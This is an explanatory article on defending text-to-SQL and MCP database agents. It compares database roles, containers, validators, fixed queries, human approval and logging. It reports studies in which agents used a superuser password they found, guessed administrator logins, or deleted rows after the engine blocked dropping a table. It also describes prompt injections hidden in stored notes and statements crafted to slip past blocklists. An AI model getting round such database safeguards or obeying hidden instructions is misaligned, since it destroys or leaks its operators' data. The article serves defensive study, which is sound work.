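The two readings also assign responsibility differently when something goes wrong. Langroid's agent ran whatever SQL the model wrote, and the resulting CVE entry names Langroid. That follows from the shell reading, since a framework that passes on unchecked SQL gives access to whatever the database connection can do. On the role reading, the developer who connected Langroid to the database as a superuser made the mistake, and Langroid's entry resembles the one that PostgreSQL's developers disputed.

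It is harder to say whether the command-execution flaw in AWS's PostgreSQL MCP server should be blamed on the server or on the customer's database role. AWS's advice to rely mainly on a narrow role supports blaming the role. But AWS also shipped the server with a read-only mode on by default, and a customer could reasonably have relied on it. A company that promises to block certain statements is responsible for letting them through, even if the customer's role was far too powerful.

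## Which limits hold?

The most reliable limit on an agent's SQL is a database role that can read only the tables the agent needs, because the engine applies it to every statement. Such a role can't keep readable data from leaking, and it may fail if the engine has an exploitable flaw, so isolating the machine is still worthwhile. Validators and human reviewers catch only some harmful statements. Restricting the agent to fixed queries is safer because it can't write its own SQL, but it then can't answer many questions.

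### Isolating the machine

Operating-system limits must apply to the process that runs the SQL. `COPY ... PROGRAM` starts a program on the database machine, so putting the sales manager's assistant in a container does not confine that program. If the assistant uses SQLite or DuckDB, the engine runs inside the assistant's process, so the container covers it. Some agents need isolation in both places. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), for example, describes a SQL agent that also has a Python interpreter for analyzing and charting results.

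The easiest measure is to run the database server under an unprivileged service account. This keeps a command from taking over the rest of the machine, but the command can still read and delete the database's own files.

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 150 attempts to hijack each of four open-source data agents. One, DB-GPT, ran in a Docker container, which gives a program its own files and processes but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. Seventeen of the attempts on DB-GPT reached the container, but none reached the host. With the other three agents, 3% to 9% of attempts reached the host, the network or files outside the permitted workspace. Some of those attempts left scheduled tasks that kept running the attacker's actions.

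Attacks had some effect on DB-GPT in 41% of attempts, more than on any of the other three agents, but the damage stayed inside its container. This suggests that a container can limit damage, though it isn't a clean test because the four agents differ in other ways too and some of the attacks used Python rather than SQL. An attacker inside the container can still use whatever people have put there, such as a folder of customer files or a password for another service. The main work in using a container is deciding what the agent needs in it.

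Blocking outgoing connections from the database machine stops a program there from downloading more software or sending the sales table to a stranger. A database server opens few connections itself, so an administrator can usually list the ones it needs, such as those for backups. The block doesn't affect query results, which travel back over the connection that the agent opened. The data can then leave in the agent's answer or through its mail tool. The agent's machine is harder to close off because it usually has to connect to the company that runs the model.

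Giving the agent a copy of the data protects the original from deletions and slow queries. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent with its own SQLite database was unresponsive for 30 minutes because a query paired every row of one 13.8-million-row table with every row of another. On a production server, a query like that could also delay the people taking orders.

A PostgreSQL replica that continuously follows the main server contains every table, including payroll, and the same roles. It accepts only read-only transactions, but a superuser can still start programs from them. A nightly export of just the sales tables exposes much less, though the manager's figures will be up to a day old. With either kind of copy, leaking a row is as harmful as leaking the original, since the data is just as confidential.

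### A role that can only read

For an agent that only looks things up, AWS recommends three PostgreSQL permissions. If the sales table is in a schema (a named group of tables) called `reporting`, an administrator could grant them like this:

```
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO assistant;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO assistant;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.sales TO assistant;
```

`CONNECT` lets the role open a connection to the database, `USAGE` lets it refer to objects in the schema, and `SELECT` lets it read the table. AWS calls a minimal role the strongest control because the database then enforces the boundary "regardless of what SQL reaches it". The limit applies whether the statement came from a hostile user, a customer's delivery note or a mistake by the model, even if a validator failed to block it.

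AWS advises against using the administrator's account, even on a managed database without a true superuser, because such accounts bypass the rules that limit which rows a user can see. They can also end other people's sessions and read the system tables that hold credentials.

In their 2023 preprint, Pedro and colleagues compared database roles with three other defenses and described roles as adding negligible overhead when queries run. A read-only role stopped four of their seven attacks, including the one in which a stored instruction changed another user's email address. It didn't stop the two attacks that read data or the one that made the chatbot give a false answer.

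AWS also advises making read-only transactions the role's default. A statement can override that default, so if the role has other privileges, the setting mainly guards against accidental writes. The role's lack of `INSERT` and `DELETE` permissions is the stronger limit.

### What the role leaves open

Datadog showed that a role with few privileges can still change some settings of its own connection, and that these changes can disrupt the next user's queries if the tool reuses the connection. Closing the connection after every call prevents this, but opening a new one each time makes calls slower.

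The role also doesn't limit how much work a permitted query makes the engine do. A time limit helps, but PostgreSQL lets a session change its own limit, so the tool should also cancel slow queries from outside the session. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *DRL*, describe software that checks a query before it runs, using `EXPLAIN` to get the engine's plan. If the plan involves reading all of a busy table, the software rewrites the query or returns it to the model for up to two more attempts.

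Leaks are harder to prevent because every query may be legitimate. Suppose the assistant can report the average bonus for a team but not anyone's individual bonus. Someone who asks for the average and the size of the team before and after a colleague joins can work out the colleague's bonus if nothing else has changed. The engine checks permissions one statement at a time, so it allows each query. Wang and colleagues found that such attacks sometimes worked even on commercial services, and they recommend tracking what an agent has disclosed over a whole session.

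The agent may also find a login with more privileges. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, stored a superuser's password in an ordinary table and gave agents restricted roles. The password appeared in query results in 106 trials, and agents used it in 24 of them without being told to. In most of those 24 trials, the task required changing a table's structure, the engine refused the change, and the agent searched until it found a way to make it. In a different task, agents tried to log in under guessed administrator names in 127 of 288 trials, and the engine refused every attempt.

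These models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and more capable ones may behave differently. As a precaution, an administrator can easily keep passwords out of tables the agent can read and make sure no default administrator password works. It also helps if the agent can't choose its login. The free-SQL tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* has an optional input for the database user's name, but it ignores that input if the company has it connect under the caller's own cloud identity.

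### What a narrow role costs

A role that is too narrow makes the agent less useful. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest sales revenue per employee. The analyst may read the sales table but not the employee table, which records who works where. The model writes correct SQL, but the database engine rejects it and the analyst gets no answer.

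Fei and colleagues added realistic roles to three standard text-to-SQL tests, creating 21,502 combinations of question and role. Many models that scored well with unrestricted access did much worse once the roles applied. Including the access rules in the prompt didn't reliably help. Some models reasoned correctly about the rules but then wrote SQL that broke them.

These failures are inconvenient, but the data stays protected because the engine still blocks the queries. The danger is that a developer who receives complaints about failed questions may give the role access to everything. A better fix is a view that shows only each department's sales revenue per employee, so the analyst can get the answer without access to the employee table.

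### What the agent's role must lack

This checklist covers both the privileges that made the attack on Langroid possible and the ways a role can obtain them, because the agent's role has to lack both.

| Engine | What to check |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Not a superuser. No membership, direct or inherited, in the three predefined roles for server files and programs. No `CREATEROLE`. No permission to call file-reading functions, or functions that run with a superuser's rights. |
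| Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL | Not in `rds_superuser`. No permission to call Lambda functions or to use cloud storage beyond what the task needs. |
| MySQL | No `FILE` or other administrative privileges. No permission to change the `mysql` system database. |
| SQL Server | Not in sysadmin or serveradmin. No `CONTROL SERVER` or `ALTER SETTINGS`. No permission to execute `xp_cmdshell`, use a SQL Server Agent proxy or call external endpoints. Not `db_owner` in `msdb`. |
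| SQLite and DuckDB | No roles to check. The application's own settings and the agent's operating-system account have to do this job. |

An administrator should repeat the check after changing any group the role belongs to. Disabling `xp_cmdshell` for the whole server also helps, but it doesn't replace the check.

### A validator in front of the role

Langroid 0.63.0 added two checks to its SQL agent in response to the flaw. The agent now parses each statement with the open-source library sqlglot and accepts only `SELECT`. It then searches the text for dangerous patterns, using a different list for each database engine. Developers can restore the old behavior by setting `allow_dangerous_operations=True`. Rapid7, a security company, describes this as an option for trusted deployments, but an agent that reads customers' messages doesn't qualify, even if every user is an employee.

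The first check is an allowlist of what its author has approved. The second is a blocklist, so it permits anything its author didn't think of. Both flaws later found in Langroid's checks were in the blocklist. According to GitLab, the list originally omitted PostgreSQL's functions for reading server files. The developers added `pg_read_file`, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) explains that the new pattern recognized only one of the several ways to write the call that PostgreSQL accepts. Version 0.65.1 fixed this in July.

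The allowlist had worked as intended in both cases, because all these statements were `SELECT`s. But it was too coarse, because it permitted statements by type, regardless of which functions they called. A list of permitted functions would have fixed this but required more upkeep.

Even a coarse allowlist has an advantage over a blocklist of statements because it refuses every statement it doesn't include. *AgentNLQ* (2026) lists nine kinds of statement that its text-to-SQL agent blocks, including `INSERT`, `DROP` and `TRUNCATE`, but `COPY` isn't among them. An allowlist that contains only `SELECT` would refuse `COPY`.

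A validator also has to check everything that reaches the engine. Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found that one, for the analytics database Apache Doris, checked the query but not the database name, which was a separate input. The server put the name in front of the query, so an attacker could put SQL in the name. The validator then examined only the first part of the combined text. Akamai recommends that servers validate every input and connect with only the privileges they need.

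For an agent that only reads data, a validator mostly guards against mistakes in the database role's permissions. It is more useful for an agent that has to change data. PostgreSQL can permit or forbid `UPDATE` on the orders table, but the same permission covers changing one order and changing all of them. A validator can refuse an `UPDATE` that has no `WHERE` clause.

### Roles and blocklists compared

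Kaya and colleagues, of the LibreDB Studio project, measured this difference by writing 22 database mistakes and running them with a script instead of a model. They compared a restricted role with a blocklist of SQL patterns on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. The table shows how many cases each defense prevented, counting only those in which a mistake would otherwise have permanently destroyed protected data.

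| Mistake | Cases | Restricted role | Stronger blocklist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a password the agent found | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleaning up live data instead of test data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
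| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statements written to evade the blocklist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a transaction, then trying to undo it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The blocklist is probably less effective than it looks, because the researchers wrote it in the same week as the mistakes it had to catch. The role looks worse than the one AWS recommends because it could insert, update and delete rows. A role with only `SELECT` should have blocked nearly every statement in the table except those that used someone else's password.

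The researchers also tested the restricted role, but not the blocklist, with live agents. In PostgreSQL, agents permanently destroyed original records in 4.9% of trials with the default superuser and in 4.9% with the restricted role. In MySQL, the figures were 7.2% and 6.7%. The role prevented agents from dropping tables, but most of these losses came from deletions that it allowed. In PostgreSQL, about half came from an instruction hidden in a support note. When the engine refused to let agents empty or drop a table to free disk space, some deleted its rows with `DELETE` instead.

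Backups limited permanent loss better than either defense. In the scripted tests, each vendor's recommended basic backup procedure restored all the protected rows. In MySQL and MariaDB, a superuser account created by one of the mistakes survived the restoration, so an administrator should also check the accounts. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In more than half of the live trials that ended in permanent loss with the default accounts, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was in the same database as the original.

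Both this study and Pedro and colleagues' comparison measured harm to data. Neither compared how well the defenses stop statements that start programs or write files on the server, so there is no such comparison for the attacks on SQLBot and Langroid. Part of the answer is predictable from PostgreSQL's own rules, which deny `COPY ... PROGRAM` to an ordinary role, but it is unknown how often a validator or a reviewer would catch the same statement.

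### Fixed queries

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not letting the model write SQL. The documentation for Google's MCP Toolbox, a program for connecting agents to databases, has an example that looks up a flight:

```
SELECT * FROM flights
WHERE airline = $1
AND flight_number = $2
LIMIT 10
```

The model supplies only an airline code and a flight number, which restores the protection of parameterised queries. The Toolbox can also fill in a value from the user's login. A sales tool could use this to limit each regional manager to their own region, and nothing in the conversation could change the region.

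SQL MCP Server offers a more general set of tools. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) lists seven, for tasks such as reading records, adding them up and running stored procedures. The model fills in the inputs, and the server's code writes the SQL. Microsoft doesn't let the model write SQL itself because models make subtle errors in complex queries. An administrator chooses which tables and procedures to expose and what each role may do with them.

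The defaults still need attention because all seven tools, including those that delete records and run procedures, are on unless someone turns them off. The short example in Microsoft's announcement allows anonymous callers every operation on the customer table, which is fine for a demonstration but a poor model for real deployments. If an administrator exposes a stored procedure that runs a Windows command, the agent can run that command too.

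Fixed queries stop an attacker from turning the assistant's SQL into a `COPY` statement or a call to `pg_read_file`. Hidden instructions can still make the model choose the wrong tool or look up the wrong customer. Google's Toolbox also has template parameters, which insert text such as a table name directly into the statement. Its developers warn that these parameters are prone to SQL injection and advise limiting them to a list of allowed values. Running all of these tools under a database role with narrow permissions is still useful in case one has a flaw.

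### Questions that nobody prepared for

An agent with fixed queries can answer only the questions that someone anticipated. The manager's assistant could have tools for sales by region and for a customer's recent orders. If the manager asks which customers bought in March, returned something and haven't ordered since, the assistant may not have a tool that fits. It then has to say so, or combine several tools and perhaps get the answer wrong.

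In *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, Bogliolo (2026) proposes that a person write and review a new query for each such question, after which the agent can answer it every time. As a rule of thumb, Bogliolo expects a small set of tools to cover about 95% of business requests. Free SQL remains the better choice for exploring data.

For familiar questions, fixed queries can also be more accurate. Bogliolo gave four small models 17 tasks from a film-rental business and compared three designs:

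| What the model could use | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Free SQL | 33% |
| Five tools designed around the business's tasks | 85% |
| Four simple tools designed around tables | 31% |

The models often got rules wrong when they wrote their own SQL. For instance, they treated every unreturned film as overdue without checking the allowed rental period. The five good tools had that rule built in, while the four simple ones left the reasoning to the model and prevented it from writing a better query.

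The benchmark favors the winning design because Bogliolo developed the tools and the scoring around the same 17 tasks. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models would probably write better SQL. The result still gives reason to doubt that safety and usefulness always conflict here.

This protection disappears if the agent also has a free-SQL tool for the remaining questions, because an attacker will use that tool instead. Google's Toolbox includes ready-made tools of this kind, which its documentation describes as "typically only safe when a developer is in the loop". Tianzhou (2026), in *Top 3 Open Source Multi-Database MCP Servers in 2026*, notes that some may have no read-only mode, row limit or time limit. Tianzhou works for Bytebase, which makes a competing product, but the criticism is consistent with Google's warning. The free-SQL tool on Google Cloud's managed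 database service accepts several statements in one string, so a company that uses it has to rely on the permissions of the account it runs under.

Bogliolo suggests giving the two kinds of access to different people under different credentials. Analysts who can read SQL could have an agent that writes queries and is connected to a copy of the data. The sales manager's assistant would have only the fixed queries.

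### Asking a person first

Human approval works best for statements that are rare and look dangerous. *AskDB* (2025) describes an agent that asks the user to confirm high-risk actions, and to confirm twice if the action can't be undone. Bytebase sends an agent's proposed changes to a reviewer before they run, as it does with employees' changes. A database administrator who saw `COPY ... PROGRAM` in a request for sales figures would probably reject it.

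Most people who use a text-to-SQL agent do so because they don't write SQL, so they can't judge a statement before approving it. If the agent describes its plan in ordinary language instead, the reviewer is relying on the same model that a hidden instruction may have compromised.

Expert reviewers miss things too. `SELECT close_month('2026-11')` looks like a request for a number, and a reviewer has to know the function to realize that it changes thousands of orders. A correct cleanup statement can do serious damage if it runs on the live database instead of the test one, so the reviewer needs to see the connection as well as the SQL. If someone collects data through a series of individually harmless queries, the reviewer has no reason to reject any one of them.

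A person who approves dozens of ordinary `SELECT` statements a day will soon stop reading them closely. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends letting users review and override the SQL in critical applications such as finance and healthcare. That seems sensible if the role and the validator have already handled the routine queries. AskDB also asks for approval before showing personal information, but a model decides what counts as personal, so any personal information it fails to recognize is shown without approval.

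### Keeping a record

Logs can show what happened and how far the damage goes, but they don't stop a statement from running. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for logs. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, at least 20% of the runs that caused damage ended without a usable report of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. The researchers advise comparing the database with its earlier state.

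A database log normally records the statement and the role that ran it. If every employee's questions go through one shared role, the log can't show who asked, and it won't contain the delivery note that influenced the model. The company has to save the user's identity, the prompt and the text the model read, and link them to each statement. Bytebase gives each agent its own identity and logs the agent's actions under it. Google Cloud offers central audit logs for its managed MCP servers.

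A program that runs under the database's service account can usually alter files that account owns, including the server's log. If the server sends each log entry to another machine as it occurs, the program cannot erase that copy later. The copies will contain customers' data and employees' questions, so the company has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them.
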